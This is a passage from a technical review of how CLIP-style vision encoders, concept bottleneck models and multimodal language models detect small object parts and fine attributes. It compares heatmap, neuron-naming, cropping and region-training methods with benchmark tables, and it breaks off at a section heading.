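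These low background shares seem to conflict with the earlier finding that surroundings cause many errors for small objects, but object size may explain the difference. Agarwal and colleagues placed objects from 33 classes on new backgrounds, then made each object smaller by generating more scenery around it.

| Model | Accuracy, original size | Accuracy, smaller object | Background share of errors, original size | Background share of errors, smaller object |
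|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 47.9% | 22.1% | 14.0% | 38.2% |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 52.2% | 25.0% | 15.6% | 33.9% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | 57.6% | 31.8% | 15.3% | 28.4% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16, 512 pixels | 64.9% | 36.4% | 20.3% | 39.3% |

For ViT-B/16, background errors rose from about 7% of all images to 25%.

The coarse maps could account for some of this increase. If an object covers four of the 196 cells and the highlighted area contains those four plus 27 cells of background, its IoU is 0.13 with the object and 0.14 with the background. The error then counts as a background error, even though the map covers the whole object. For an object of 60 cells, the map would have to highlight about three times as much background before the error counted as a background error.

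The split into foreground and background also can't reveal errors about parts. If the score for "a red head" came from the woodpecker's wings, the heatmap would still be on the bird and count as foreground.

### How CLIP-Dissect names a neuron

Names for neurons have a similar problem with location. *CLIP-Dissect* needs a network to explain, a large set of unlabeled "probe" images and a vocabulary, usually the 20,000 most common English words. It works in three steps:

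1. CLIP scores every probe image against every word.
2. The network processes the same images. For each neuron, the method averages the activation over all positions in the image, which leaves one number per image.
3. The method looks for the word whose CLIP scores best match the neuron's activations.

Simple cosine similarity works poorly for the third step, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. *CLIP-Dissect* concentrates on the images that activate it most. Let $B_k$ be this set for neuron k, and let p(t | x) be the probability of word t for image x after a softmax over the vocabulary. The match is

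$$\text{match}(t,k) = \sum_{x \in B_k} \log p(t \mid x) \;-\; \lambda \log p(t)$$

The first term is high when the word fits all of the neuron's top images. The second lowers the match for words that fit the top images of many neurons. (The version that works best uses the top 100 images and gives slightly less weight to those further down the list.)

The method correctly named 95% of the neurons in the final layer of a ResNet-50 when its vocabulary was the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Each of those neurons stands for a whole class, so its correct name describes the main object in the photo.

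### Why a license plate can become a "car"

Suppose a neuron responds only to license plates. Its top images are photos of cars with visible plates. Step 1 scores the whole photo, which "car" usually fits better than "license plate", and this advantage adds up over the top images. The second term works against "car" if other neurons also have cars in their top images, but it may not be enough to offset the advantage. Step 2 discards the position of the activation, so a neuron for headlights with the same average activation on every photo would get exactly the same name.

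*CLIP-Dissect* acknowledges that its main limitation is ignoring location. It gave the name "zebra" to a neuron that probably detects stripes, and "underwater" to one that probably detects blue. Even when the probe images included no birds, it gave the correct species to 22 of 59 bird neurons. A correct name therefore doesn't show that the top images contain the thing it describes.

In another check, two people compared the names of 500 random neurons with the ten photos that activated each neuron most. The average score was 65.5%, where 100% would mean that every name fit. This check can miss errors about small parts, because the name "car" fits ten photos of cars even if the neuron responds only to their license plates.

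Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested the naming step on simulated neurons whose correct names were known. They took human-drawn outlines of 40 object parts from Part-ImageNet and treated each outline as the activation of a neuron that responds only to that part. The vocabulary had 51 names, one for each part and each of 11 broader categories, such as "bird" and "car".

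They compared *CLIP-Dissect* with a version that keeps location information. This version uses CLIP-DINOiser, a modified CLIP that produces text-aligned embeddings for individual patches. The matching function is the same, but it compares activations with scores at each position in each image instead of once per image.

| Name given to the part | *CLIP-Dissect* | Spatial method |
|---|---|---|
| Correct part | 37.5% (15 of 40) | 45% (18 of 40) |
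| The object it belongs to | 27.5% (11 of 40) | 20% (8 of 40) |
| Another wrong name | 35% (14 of 40) | 35% (14 of 40) |

Even with perfectly localized activations, *CLIP-Dissect* named most parts incorrectly. It did far better than random guessing, which would be right 2% of the time, but it gave more than a quarter of the parts the name of the whole object. The spatial method named three more parts correctly, but with only 40 parts, that difference could be due to chance. It gave just as many parts a wrong name other than the whole object's, so context is not the only source of error.

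Naming real neurons is harder than this test, because they are rarely so precise and a vocabulary of 20,000 words offers many more wrong answers. The test may also favor large parts. If *CLIP-Dissect* averages an outline over the image in the usual way, the result is the share of the image that the part covers, so the name depends on the photos in which the part is largest.

Benou and Riklin Raviv also asked people about 15 features that the two methods had named differently. Unlike in the earlier check, participants could see the highlighted part of the photo that each name was supposed to describe. They preferred the spatial names overall.

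### Conclusions from a plausible map or name

If a heatmap for "a red head" is bright on a woodpecker's head, what this shows depends on how the map was made. A map that compares patches with text shows that those patches match the phrase, but they may have had little effect on CLIP's score for the image. A map made by removing regions shows that the score depended on the highlighted area. Neither shows that the color mattered, because the map for "a black head" might look the same. To check, a user can compare the maps for the two phrases, or recolor the head and see whether the score changes.

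Kuroki and Yamasaki ran a related check on an indigo bunting that ResNet-50 had classified as a goldfinch. "Yellow" counted strongly against the correct class, and masking the regions that the map marked as yellow corrected the prediction. This confirms that the regions affected the classification, but it is weaker evidence that their color was the reason, because the mask also hid their shape and texture.

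A plausible name from *CLIP-Dissect* shows that a neuron tends to be active in photos that CLIP associates with the word. This can be enough for broad comparisons. In *From Colors to Classes* (2025), Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues used such names to study four vision transformers, and found mostly colors and textures in early layers and more objects and organisms in later ones. They kept only neurons whose match was above the layer's average. This removes weak matches, but a neuron that detects license plates can match "car" very well, so some of the "objects" in later layers could be parts.

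To decide whether a neuron detects cars or license plates, a user needs photos that show one without the other. A license plate detector should respond to a plate on a garage wall but not to a car whose plate is covered.

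## Do cropping, region-level training and localized explanations repair the problem?

Researchers have tried to repair CLIP's weakness with small parts and fine attributes in three ways. Cropping a photo before encoding gives the encoder more pixels for each part. Region-level training changes the encoder itself. Localized explanations, applied after encoding, tie each concept's score to a place in the image. Each method improves results on some tests but can leave others unchanged. In one experiment, training moved the heatmaps for bird concepts onto the correct part of the bird almost every time, but the concept scores depended on that part hardly more than before.

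### Covering a photo with crops

If a woodpecker's head covers 1% of a 2,240 × 2,240 pixel photo, it is about 224 pixels wide. Ordinary preprocessing shrinks it to about 22 pixels, while a crop around the head could keep all 224. But someone checking for "a red head" usually doesn't know where the head is, or whether the photo shows one.

Zhang and colleagues therefore use a fixed set of crops called Complete Cover. They assume that CLIP can recognize an object if its side is at least 1/k of the crop's side. With k = 10, the whole photo is enough for any object that covers at least 1% of it. For smaller objects, the method adds grids of smaller and smaller crops, so that every object should be large enough in at least one of them.

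To estimate how many crops this takes, consider crops whose sides are 1/k, 2/k, 3/k and so on of the photo's side. Covering the photo with crops of side j/k takes about (k/j)² of them, so the total is about

$$k^2\left(1+\frac{1}{2^2}+\frac{1}{3^2}+\dots\right) = k^2\,\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

For k = 10, this gives about 164 crops. The actual procedure uses six grids with 1, 4, 9, 16, 36 and 100 crops, or 166 in total. The cutoff at 1/k is a simplification, because CLIP's search results on LVIS got gradually worse as objects became smaller.

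The simplest way to use the crops is to compare a phrase with all 166 and keep the highest score. Zhang and colleagues also trained a small transformer, DetailCLIP, to merge the crop embeddings $u_i$ into one vector v. For each class name with text embedding w, the training minimizes

$$\big(v \cdot w - \max_i\, u_i \cdot w\big)^2$$

The merged vector should then give each name about the same score as the best crop does. This training needs a list of class names but no boxes around objects. The table shows Recall@1, the share of relevant photos that the search ranks high enough:

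| Images and encoder | Whole image | Best of 166 crops | Merged vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial scenes, large objects, ViT-B/32 | 13.6% | 15.3% | 16.3% |
| Artificial scenes, small objects, ViT-B/32 | 4.4% | 14.6% | 14.7% |
| LVIS photos, ViT-B/16 | 7.5% | 9.4% | 7.7% |
| LVIS photos, ViT-L/14 | 15.1% | 22.0% | 15.3% |
| COCO photos, ViT-L/14 | 56.7% | 59.4% | 62.6% |

In the artificial scenes, the crops more than tripled recall for small objects, from below the estimated chance level of 8.5% to above it. They also helped on LVIS, but the merged vector lost nearly all of that gain, possibly because one vector doesn't have room for the details that distinguish LVIS's 1,230 kinds of object. On COCO, which has only 80 kinds, the merged vector did better than the separate crops.

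Keeping the crops separate is expensive. The encoder has to run 166 times per photo, and the embeddings take up 333 kilobytes instead of 2.2. Taking the highest score also creates more chances for a false alarm. Suppose that a phrase describes nothing in the photo and has a 1% chance of passing the threshold in any one crop. If the crops were independent, the chance that at least one of them passes would be

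$$1-(1-0.01)^{166} \approx 81\%$$

Overlapping crops contain many of the same pixels, so the real figure would be lower. Still, a threshold that works for whole photos would be too low for the highest-scoring of 166 crops. This is acceptable for search, which only ranks photos, but not for concept detection, which requires a yes-or-no decision.

Better placement of the crops would solve only part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues also cropped every object in the artificial scenes along its true box, as a perfect detector would. With these crops, Recall@1 on the full mixture of sizes was 32.4%, so CLIP still missed about two thirds of the relevant scenes. Recall@1 was 22.6% with Complete Cover and 10.6% with whole images.

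Cropping can't add detail that the camera didn't record. If the woodpecker's head was only 22 pixels wide in the original file, enlarging it produces a blur. A tight crop also removes context that may be necessary, because a patch of red feathers could belong to the head or the breast. When Bianchi and colleagues tested fine attributes on cropped objects, CLIP still ranked several false captions above the true one.

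### How region-level training changes the loss

CLIP's ordinary loss compares whole images with whole captions. Region-level training adds a comparison between part of an image and a phrase about that part. Typically, the encoder pools the patch features inside a box into a vector r, and the loss compares r with the embedding t of the box's caption. A simplified version for one region is

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{r\cdot t/\tau}}{e^{r\cdot t/\tau}+\sum_j e^{r\cdot t_j/\tau}+\sum_k e^{r\cdot h_k/\tau}}$$

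The vectors $t_j$ represent captions of other regions. The vectors $h_k$ represent hard negatives, which are copies of the true caption with an attribute changed, such as "a brown head" in place of "a red head".

The measurements by Xue and colleagues help explain why hard negatives matter. A wrong class name lowered CLIP's score (multiplied by 100) by 5.91 on average, while a wrong description lowered it by only 0.23. If a region's only competing caption names another kind of object, the loss at the temperature cap is log(1 + e⁻⁵·⁹¹), or about 0.003, so training changes almost nothing. If the competing caption has the right object but the wrong attribute, the loss is log(1 + e⁻⁰·²³), or about 0.58, and the encoders have to distinguish attributes, such as red from brown, to reduce it.

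FG-CLIP combines region captions with hard negatives. (Bianchi and colleagues use the same name for an unrelated code repository.) According to *MulCLIP* (Truong, Ta Quang and Le, 2025), FG-CLIP first trains on more than a billion images with long and short captions, then adds the hard negatives and regions found by an object detector in a second stage. Zohra and colleagues report totals of 40 million region boxes and 10 million hard negatives.

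The table compares models of the same size on FG-OVD, the benchmark by Bianchi and colleagues. On its Hard level, false captions differ from the true one by a single attribute.

| Model (ViT-B/16) | Region boxes | Hard negatives | Hard | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | No | No | 12.0% | 22.2% |
| CLIP, trained further on long captions | No | No | 22.0% | 44.2% |
| FG-CLIP without hard negatives | Yes | No | 24.5% | 49.5% |
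| FineCLIP | Yes | No | 26.8% | 50.4% |
| β-CLIP | No | No | 30.9% | 60.4% |
| FG-CLIP | Yes | Yes | 46.1% | 68.7% |

FG-CLIP gained 34.1 points over CLIP on the Hard level, and 21.6 of those points (63%) came with the hard negatives. The other 12.5 came from region boxes, longer captions and far more training data combined. Long captions alone raised CLIP's accuracy by 10 points in the second row, so the boxes may have contributed little. But the long-caption model and FG-CLIP trained on different data, so subtracting one gain from the other gives only a rough estimate of the boxes' effect.

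β-CLIP provides a cleaner estimate of what localization adds, because Zohra and colleagues trained it on the same captions as the model in the second row. They split each long caption into sentences and phrases, for up to 36 texts per photo. Each text then collects information from the patch tokens that match it best, and the loss compares the result with all the texts in the batch. This raised accuracy from 22.0% to 30.9% without boxes or hard negatives. The extra attention step is necessary only in training, so the finished model computes one embedding per image, like CLIP.

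The parameter β controls how the loss treats different texts about the same photo. At β = 0, only a text's own image vector counts as a match, so the loss pushes "a brown dog" away from the image vector for "a dog on a sofa", even if both describe the same animal. At β = 0.5, other texts about the photo count as partial matches. Accuracy on the Hard level was 3.6% at β = 0 and 30.9% at β = 0.5.

The gain from hard negatives may overstate FG-CLIP's progress, since the false captions in its training data and in the benchmark both swap attributes. Even so, FG-CLIP picks a wrong caption for more than half of the objects. The benchmark also supplies a box around each object, while someone checking a photo for "a red head" would first have to find the head.

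### Does whole-image recognition suffer?

Training CLIP on regions can make it worse at matching whole images with captions, and many explanation methods rely on that matching. *HarmoCLIP* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to methods that pull each region's features toward the embedding of the whole image.

HarmoCLIP combines CLIP's ordinary loss with two others. A word loss matches words in the caption with the boxes they describe. A crop loss compares each region's features with the embedding that an unchanged copy of CLIP gives to a crop of the region, so the model learns to imitate cropping in a single pass. Zeng and colleagues measured accuracy at naming the object in a box and at finding the right caption for a COCO photo:

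| Losses used in training | Naming the object in a box | Finding the caption |
|---|---|---|
| None (original encoder) | 33.2% | 57.3% |
| Ordinary loss | 37.4% | 62.9% |
| Ordinary and word losses | 35.5% | 70.1% |
| Ordinary and crop losses | 44.3% | 57.7% |
| All three | 42.3% | 68.2% |

Compared with ordinary training, the crop loss improved region naming but worsened results on captions, and the word loss did the opposite. Using the two losses together improved both tasks. However, HarmoCLIP was trained on COCO images and captions, so part of its gain on COCO comes from training on the same dataset.

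*Fine-Grained CLIP Fine-Tuning with Self-Annotated Region Alignment* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) introduced SFF-CLIP, which trains without boxes. It extracts phrases such as "black car" from a caption and makes a Grad-ECLIP heatmap for each one. It then pools the patch features, weighted by the heatmap, and trains the result to match the phrase. After training on COCO, accuracy at naming objects in boxes rose from 41.4% to 62.2% on COCO and from 18.6% to 29.4% on ADE20K, another dataset of everyday scenes. FG-CLIP, trained on far more data, reached 61.2% and 30.3%.

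SFF-CLIP learns from its own heatmaps, which is risky for small parts. If the heatmap for "a red head" highlights the trunk, training ties the phrase more closely to the trunk. Zhao and colleagues give less weight to phrases whose heatmaps are weak everywhere. Without this step, accuracy fell to 39.5%, below the original encoder's. The step should filter out words that match nothing in the photo, but it can't detect a strong heatmap in the wrong place.

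Flickr30k is a better test of whole-image ability because none of these models trained on it. The table shows how often each model ranks the right photo or caption first, before and after additional training.

| Model | Finding the photo for a caption | Finding the caption for a photo |
|---|---|---|
| β-CLIP | 62.1% → 62.6% | 81.9% → 73.2% |
| β-CLIP, sigmoid version | 62.1% → 69.8% | 81.9% → 83.4% |
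| FG-CLIP | 62.1% → 76.4% | 81.9% → 90.7% |
| HarmoCLIP | 71.2% → 76.5% | 85.7% → 90.8% |
| SFF-CLIP | 73.6% → 77.4% | 88.6% → 90.8% |

(HarmoCLIP and SFF-CLIP started from EVA-CLIP, a stronger CLIP-style encoder. For FG-CLIP, "before" means OpenAI's CLIP.)

The β-CLIP version with the best attribute scores dropped nearly nine points on caption retrieval. The sigmoid version of β-CLIP, which scores each image-text pair separately, avoided that drop but reached only 20.1% on FG-OVD's Hard level. SFF-CLIP had no loss, but ordinary training on the same photos gave almost the same Flickr30k results.

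Other methods do much worse. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, CLIPSelf, which trains only the image encoder, lowered the score for finding captions from 88.6% to 49.9%. The size of these losses depends heavily on the setup. For the older method RegionCLIP, Zeng and colleagues list 3.9% on this task, while Zhao and colleagues got 81.1% after retraining it from the same encoder as the other methods.

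SigLIP 2 also learned from region captions, but during its original training. It has the best Flickr30k results among the models of this size in Zhao and colleagues' comparison, at 80.7% and 93.0%. However, the paper on FG-CLIP's successor, FG-CLIP 2, reports that SigLIP 2 of the same size scored only 24.9% on FG-OVD's Hard level, about the same as FG-CLIP without hard negatives. Strong whole-image matching and training on region captions don't seem to be enough for a model to recognize fine attributes.

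A retrained encoder is also a different model. If a classifier uses OpenAI's CLIP, FG-CLIP might describe the photo more accurately, but its scores wouldn't show which details the classifier used.

### Linking concepts to places in the image

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) can also use location directly. VLG-CBM uses an object detector to find each concept in the training photos, takes its concept labels from the detector's boxes, and trains on additional crops around them. A concept gets a positive label only if the detector finds it. The trained model can still infer the concept from the rest of the photo, because the labels don't require the concept's score to depend on what is inside the box.

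SALF-CBM computes a map for every concept from local image features. Benou and Riklin Raviv, who also developed SALF-CBM, take a different approach in LG-CBM. They train one sparse autoencoder on CLIP's patch tokens and another on its image embedding. (A sparse autoencoder rewrites a vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned set.) A matrix C then links the two sets:

$$z_{\text{global}} \approx \text{ReLU}(C\,\bar z_{\text{local}} + b)$$

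Here $\bar z_{\text{local}}$ is the average activation of each local feature over the image. Most entries of C are zero, so an explanation can link a global feature such as "street" to a few local ones, like cars and a crosswalk, and show where they are in the image.

Benou and Riklin Raviv measured "locality", which is higher when the maps match human outlines more closely. They took the SALF-CBM figures from the study that introduced CFM, another model with local concepts.

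| Model | Locality, Part-ImageNet | Locality, COCO-Stuff | ImageNet accuracy | Places accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALF-CBM | 16.4 | 19.5 | 76.3% | 49.4% |
| CFM | 44.3 | 44.5 | 78.9% | 55.4% |
| LG-CBM | 49.1 | 50.7 | 78.4% | 54.5% |
| Linear classifier without concepts | – | – | 80.2% | 55.1% |

LG-CBM classifies almost as accurately as a model without concepts, and its maps match the outlines about three times as well as SALF-CBM's. However, a map can be in the right place and still be given the wrong name. The naming method that accompanies LG-CBM named only 45% of parts correctly, even with perfect outlines.

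The link between local features and predictions is also indirect. LG-CBM's classifier uses the global features, which are computed directly from the image embedding. The matrix C approximates them from the local features and reproduces about 80% of their variation. C could therefore link "street" to a crosswalk because the two usually occur together, even if the crosswalk had no effect on this prediction.

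Benou and Riklin Raviv tested the links by suppressing a part's local feature within that part's outline. For "snake body", this lowered the probability of the predicted class by up to 16.7% on average, while suppressing random features had almost no effect. Because the change reaches the classifier through C, the test shows that C passes on specific changes, but not what CLIP's encoder used in the original photo.

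### Training scores on the right region

In November 2026, Yan, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Truly Grounds a Concept?*, introduced EA-CBM, which trains the concept scores themselves on annotated regions. Each concept c has a learned filter $w_c$ that gives every patch token $F_p$ an evidence value. The concept's score is the average over all N patches:

$$e_c(p) = w_c \cdot F_p + b_c, \qquad z_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_p e_c(p)$$

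The map therefore adds up exactly to the score that the classifier uses. (CHILI also divides a CLIP score among patches, but it only reweights a model that has already been trained.) During training, EA-CBM uses outlines of the parts in three additional losses:

- Region matching requires the features inside an outline to fit their own concept's filter better than the filters of other concepts.
- Spatial grounding raises the evidence inside the outline and lowers it outside. Each area counts equally, whatever its size, so a small part isn't swamped by the background.
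- The perturbation loss blurs the part and, separately, other areas of the object. It requires the score to fall more when the blur covers the part.

Yan and colleagues tested EA-CBM and 12 other CBMs with CLIP's ViT-L/14 as the encoder. A concept's heatmap counts as a hit if a 90 × 90 pixel window around its peak touches the right part. The table gives the share of hits, then class accuracy.

| Dataset | Label-free CBM | VLG-CBM | EA-CBM |
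|---|---|---|---|
| PACO-LVIS (everyday objects) | 55.5%, 81.7% | 30.3%, 78.1% | 83.2%, 88.4% |
| Pascal-Part (objects and animals) | 57.6%, 91.4% | 56.5%, 94.3% | 89.7%, 96.5% |
| MonuMAI (monuments) | 63.8%, 72.6% | 44.7%, 87.1% | 91.0%, 92.1% |
| FunnyBirds (generated birds) | 66.5%, 19.8% | 61.8%, 81.0% | 99.4%, 94.7% |
| CUB (birds) | 34.3%, 76.1% | 22.4%, 78.1% | 98.4%, 86.0% |
| CelebA (faces) | 91.3%, 33.6% | 17.5%, 35.3% | 99.9%, 40.9% |

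EA-CBM had more hits than the other 12 models on every dataset, beating the best of them by 8.6 to 42.2 points. It was also more accurate than a linear classifier on the same encoder. VLG-CBM had fewer hits than the label-free CBM on every dataset, so labels from a detector didn't improve the heatmaps here. The test counts any concept that a model leaves out as a miss, which may have lowered VLG-CBM's results.

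The window makes the test lenient. A part that covers 1% of the image is about 22 pixels wide, so the window touches it whenever the peak falls within a 112 × 112 pixel square around the part's center. That square covers a quarter of the image, so a random peak would count as a hit about 25% of the time. For parts that cover less than 1% of the image, EA-CBM averaged 83.8% on five datasets, while three of the strongest other models scored between 38.8% and 52.1%.

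Drawing outlines takes a lot of work, but EA-CBM can be trained with few of them. When only 200 of the 3,994 CUB training photos had outlines and concept labels, and the rest had only species labels, its heatmaps still hit the right part 85.5% of the time.

### A heatmap can improve while the score does not

Yan and colleagues also removed parts from photos to test whether the scores depended on them. They filled the part with the average color of the rest of the image, and for comparison they filled areas of about the same size elsewhere on the object. They then counted how often the score fell more when the part was missing. A score that responded equally to any damage would pass about half the time. These are the results on CUB for versions of EA-CBM trained with different losses:

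| Region losses used in training | Heatmap hits the part | Score falls more when the part is missing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 66.3% |
| Region matching and spatial grounding | 98.2% | 66.6% |
| Perturbation only | 23.5% | 95.2% |
| All three | 98.4% | 96.1% |

Region matching and spatial grounding made the heatmaps almost perfect without making the scores depend more on the part. The perturbation loss alone had nearly the opposite effect. A heatmap can highlight the right part even if the score depends little on it, because a patch token over the woodpecker's head can also carry information about the rest of the bird. Each version was trained only once, but the differences are very large.

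In this respect, EA-CBM does more than produce a better heatmap. When it was trained with all three losses, removing the named part lowered its scores more in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 51% to 83% for a concept embedding model (CEM). Yan and colleagues filled the removed parts differently in training and testing, so EA-CBM didn't just learn to recognize one kind of damage.

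Better grounding did not make EA-CBM's concept predictions on CUB more accurate. Their mean average precision was 32.0% with the region losses and 32.8% without them. Noisy labels may limit both scores, but a model can evidently base its prediction on the beak region and still get the beak's shape wrong.

### Does a better encoder give more faithful explanations?

None of the studies discussed here shows that region-level training makes a concept bottleneck model's scores depend more on the parts they name. Testing this would mean replacing CLIP with an encoder such as FG-CLIP in the same model and checking whether this happens. The available comparisons change the encoder in other ways, and most measure heatmaps rather than how much the scores depend on a part.

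Yan and colleagues repeated their heatmap test with RN50, an older and weaker CLIP encoder. Switching from RN50 to ViT-L/14 raised the label-free CBM's share of hits on all six datasets. It lowered the CEM's share on five of the six, although the CEM's class accuracy rose on five. The two encoders' heatmaps also came from different layers and had different grids, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the encoder.

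Benou and Riklin Raviv replaced CLIP with DINOv2, the encoder that Tong and colleagues used to find visible differences that CLIP misses. With DINOv2, LG-CBM's locality rose from 49.1 to 49.3 on Part-ImageNet and fell from 50.7 to 48.4 on COCO-Stuff. Kuroki and Yamasaki found more accurate heatmaps when they replaced CLIP with SigLIP, but they measured whether the maps matched outlines, which doesn't establish faithfulness.

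EA-CBM suggests that the encoder is often not what limits grounding. When Yan and colleagues froze the whole encoder and trained only the concept filters and the classifier, the heatmaps hit the right part on CUB 95.5% of the time. With a trainable last layer but no region losses, they hit it only 17.8% of the time. CLIP's patch tokens already contained enough information to locate the parts, but concept and species labels alone didn't train the model to use it. Species accuracy fell from 85.9% to 75.5% with the frozen encoder, so a better encoder could still help a model identify what is in the regions it locates.

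## Do multimodal language models miss small details too, and can their stated reasons be trusted?

Multimodal language models, which take images as input and answer in text, also miss small details, although current ones can read text that covers a tiny fraction of a photo. If a user asks why the bird in the woodpecker photo is a red-headed woodpecker, the model might zoom in on the head and answer that the head is red. But in experiments with several open models, the answer hardly depended on the region the model had zoomed in on.

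### How these models receive an image

These models also start with a vision encoder that produces patch tokens. A connector, usually a small network, converts them into image tokens, which the language model processes together with the question. LLaVA-1.5 passes on all of its patch tokens, while BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP condense theirs into a fixed number of tokens.

This design avoids two of the ways CLIP loses information, because it doesn't have to fit the image into one vector or get the answer from a cosine similarity. The language model also has the question when it uses the image tokens, which helps explain why LLaVA-1.5 did so much better than CLIP with the same frozen encoder. But the language model can't recover details that resizing removed or that the encoder didn't keep in its patch tokens.

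Newer models receive larger images than CLIP does. According to *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026), Claude's recent models receive a 4,000 × 3,000 pixel photo resized to 2,212 pixels wide, which takes about 4,700 tokens. Gemini turns the same photo into 1,064 tokens by default. A woodpecker's head that fills 1% of the photo therefore covers the area of about 47 tokens in Claude and 11 in Gemini, compared with 2.6 patches in CLIP's ViT-L/14 at 224 pixels.

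### Why older models misread small text

Models from 2023 performed clearly worse on small objects. In *Exploring Perceptual Limitation of Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024) sorted questions about photos into five groups by the relative size of the object or text each question asked about. All seven models they tested did worse as the object or text became smaller. The gap between groups reached 22 points for BLIP-2 on questions about text, and 9 points for GPT-4V.

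They also tested the effect of relative size separately from the amount of detail. They took tiny numbers on a white background and enlarged them up to 5.5 times, which made them blurry but added no information. Most of the five models tested read the enlarged numbers better, so models can misread numbers that fill too little of the image even when the pixels hold enough detail. LLaVA-1.5 improved little, and Qwen-VL-Chat, which had been trained on a large amount of text in images, did about equally well at every size.

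A follow-up, *MLLMs Know Where to Look* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2025), used TextVQA, a set of questions about text in everyday photos. The researchers called the box around the text containing the answer small if it covered less than 0.5% of the photo (773 questions) and large if it covered at least 5% (1,186 questions). They then cropped the smallest square around the box, enlarged it to the model's input size and gave it to the model along with the original photo.

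| Model | Small text, photo only | Small text, with crop | Large text, photo only | Large text, with crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1% | 55.8% | 36.3% | 45.7% |
| InstructBLIP | 21.8% | 69.6% | 45.3% | 53.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4% | 70.0% | 50.7% | 57.0% |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 71.1% |
| GPT-4o | 65.8% | 75.6% | 69.2% | 71.7% |

The crop test shows that the way the text appears in the photo causes many of the errors, because the question, the photo and the model stay the same. Comparing the first and third columns can't show this, since they cover different questions and the ones about small text might be harder. With the crop, however, four of the five models did better on small text than on large text.

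A crop also tells the model where to look, so the gain could come from easier searching instead of easier reading. To find out, Zhang and colleagues measured how much attention the language model paid to each part of the photo as it began its answer. Some patches attract attention whatever the question is, so the researchers divided the attention A for each question q by the attention for a generic request q′ to describe the image:

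$$A_{\text{rel}} = \frac{A(\text{photo}, q)}{A(\text{photo}, q')}, \qquad \text{attention ratio} = \frac{\text{total } A_{\text{rel}} \text{ inside the answer's box}}{\text{average total over all boxes of that size}}$$

A ratio of 1 would mean that the correct box gets no more attention than any other. In the four open models, the average ratio was well above 1 in most layers, and it was about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. These models often attended to the right place and still misread it. In one example, the answer was "ama" when the photo showed "moma". The ratios are averages over many photos, though, so in some photos the model may also have failed to attend to the right place.

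### Letting the model choose the crop

If a model's attention usually marks the right place, it can also be used to select the crop. Zhang and colleagues did this with ViCrop, a method that needs no training. It raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 47.8% to 55.2% on TextVQA, and from 42.4% to 62.3% on V\*Bench, a set of 191 questions about small objects in high-resolution photos. When the researchers used CLIP to select the region instead, accuracy on TextVQA reached only 48.6%, so CLIP was poor at locating the small text.

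Automatic cropping doesn't always help newer models. *Pay More Attention To Text In High-Resolution MLLMs* (2026) applied ViCrop to Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 50.1% on one set of real-world photos but fell from 46.5% to 37.4% on ZoomBench. According to *Thinking Once Is Enough* (2026), ZoomBench has 845 questions designed to test small, localized details. ViCrop picks a single region, and Zhang and colleagues had already found that it helps little with counting or relations between objects.

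### What current models can read and find

In November 2026, Vohra and Xu tested seven recent models on random five-character codes, each marked by a red ring so that the model didn't have to search for it. On a small image, the smallest letters each model could read half the time were at most 6 pixels tall. For a 7,680 × 4,320 photo at default settings, they estimate that the letters must be 11 pixels tall for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 13 for Gemini 3.8 Flash, or about 0.3% of the photo's height, because the services shrink the photo.

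Finding and judging an unmarked object is harder. Vohra and Xu also asked 601 multiple-choice questions about small details in large photos. They sent each photo whole, as an overview with up to nine tiles, or through a two-step zoom in which the model picks a region and then receives a crop of it.

| Model | Whole photo | Tiles | Two-step zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2% | 73.7% | 73.5% |
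| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4% | 83.5% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 58.6% | 70.5% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7% | 83.7% | 82.2% |

(GPT-6.1 Sol's first figure is low mainly because OpenAI's default setting rejected 215 of the photos as too large. On the photos it accepted, the model scored 79.0%.)

Shrinking doesn't explain the whole gain from tiles. On the 304 photos that Claude received at full size, tiles still raised accuracy by 12.2 points with Haiku and 5.3 with Sonnet. Vohra and Xu think this is because the object fills more of a tile than of the whole photo.

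*Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* offers a related explanation, which is that a model does worse when it has to search more content at once. The researchers asked models to locate every copy of a symbol in architectural drawings. When they packed eight tiles into one request at the same scale, GPT-5.6 found 47% of the symbols instead of 77%. Object size still matters as well. For an object m pixels wide, an image scaled by a factor s and tokens t pixels wide, the object spans

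$$S = \frac{m\,s}{t}$$

tokens per side. Depending on the model, S had to be between less than 0.3 and 1.28 for the model to find half of the targets. Newer models need less, but doubling S over a whole image always takes four times as many tokens.

Older benchmarks no longer show much of this weakness. *VisualNeedle* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models from the first half of 2026 that could call a cropping tool. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 both scored 97.4% on V\*Bench. On HR-Bench, which uses photos of up to 8K resolution, they scored 88.0% and 94.5%, respectively. *Focus When Necessary* (2026) reports human accuracy of 87% on HR-Bench.

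Chen and colleagues therefore wrote 300 harder questions about crowded street views, shelves, maps and documents. In 99% of them, the target covers at most 1% of the image. No model scored above 18% without the tool. With it, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 56.0% and GPT-5.4 reached 31.2%, compared with 63.0% for the majority vote of three people. GPT-5.4 scored lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro even though it zoomed in more, making 11 crops per question on average while Gemini made fewer than four.

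### Does the answer depend on the crop?

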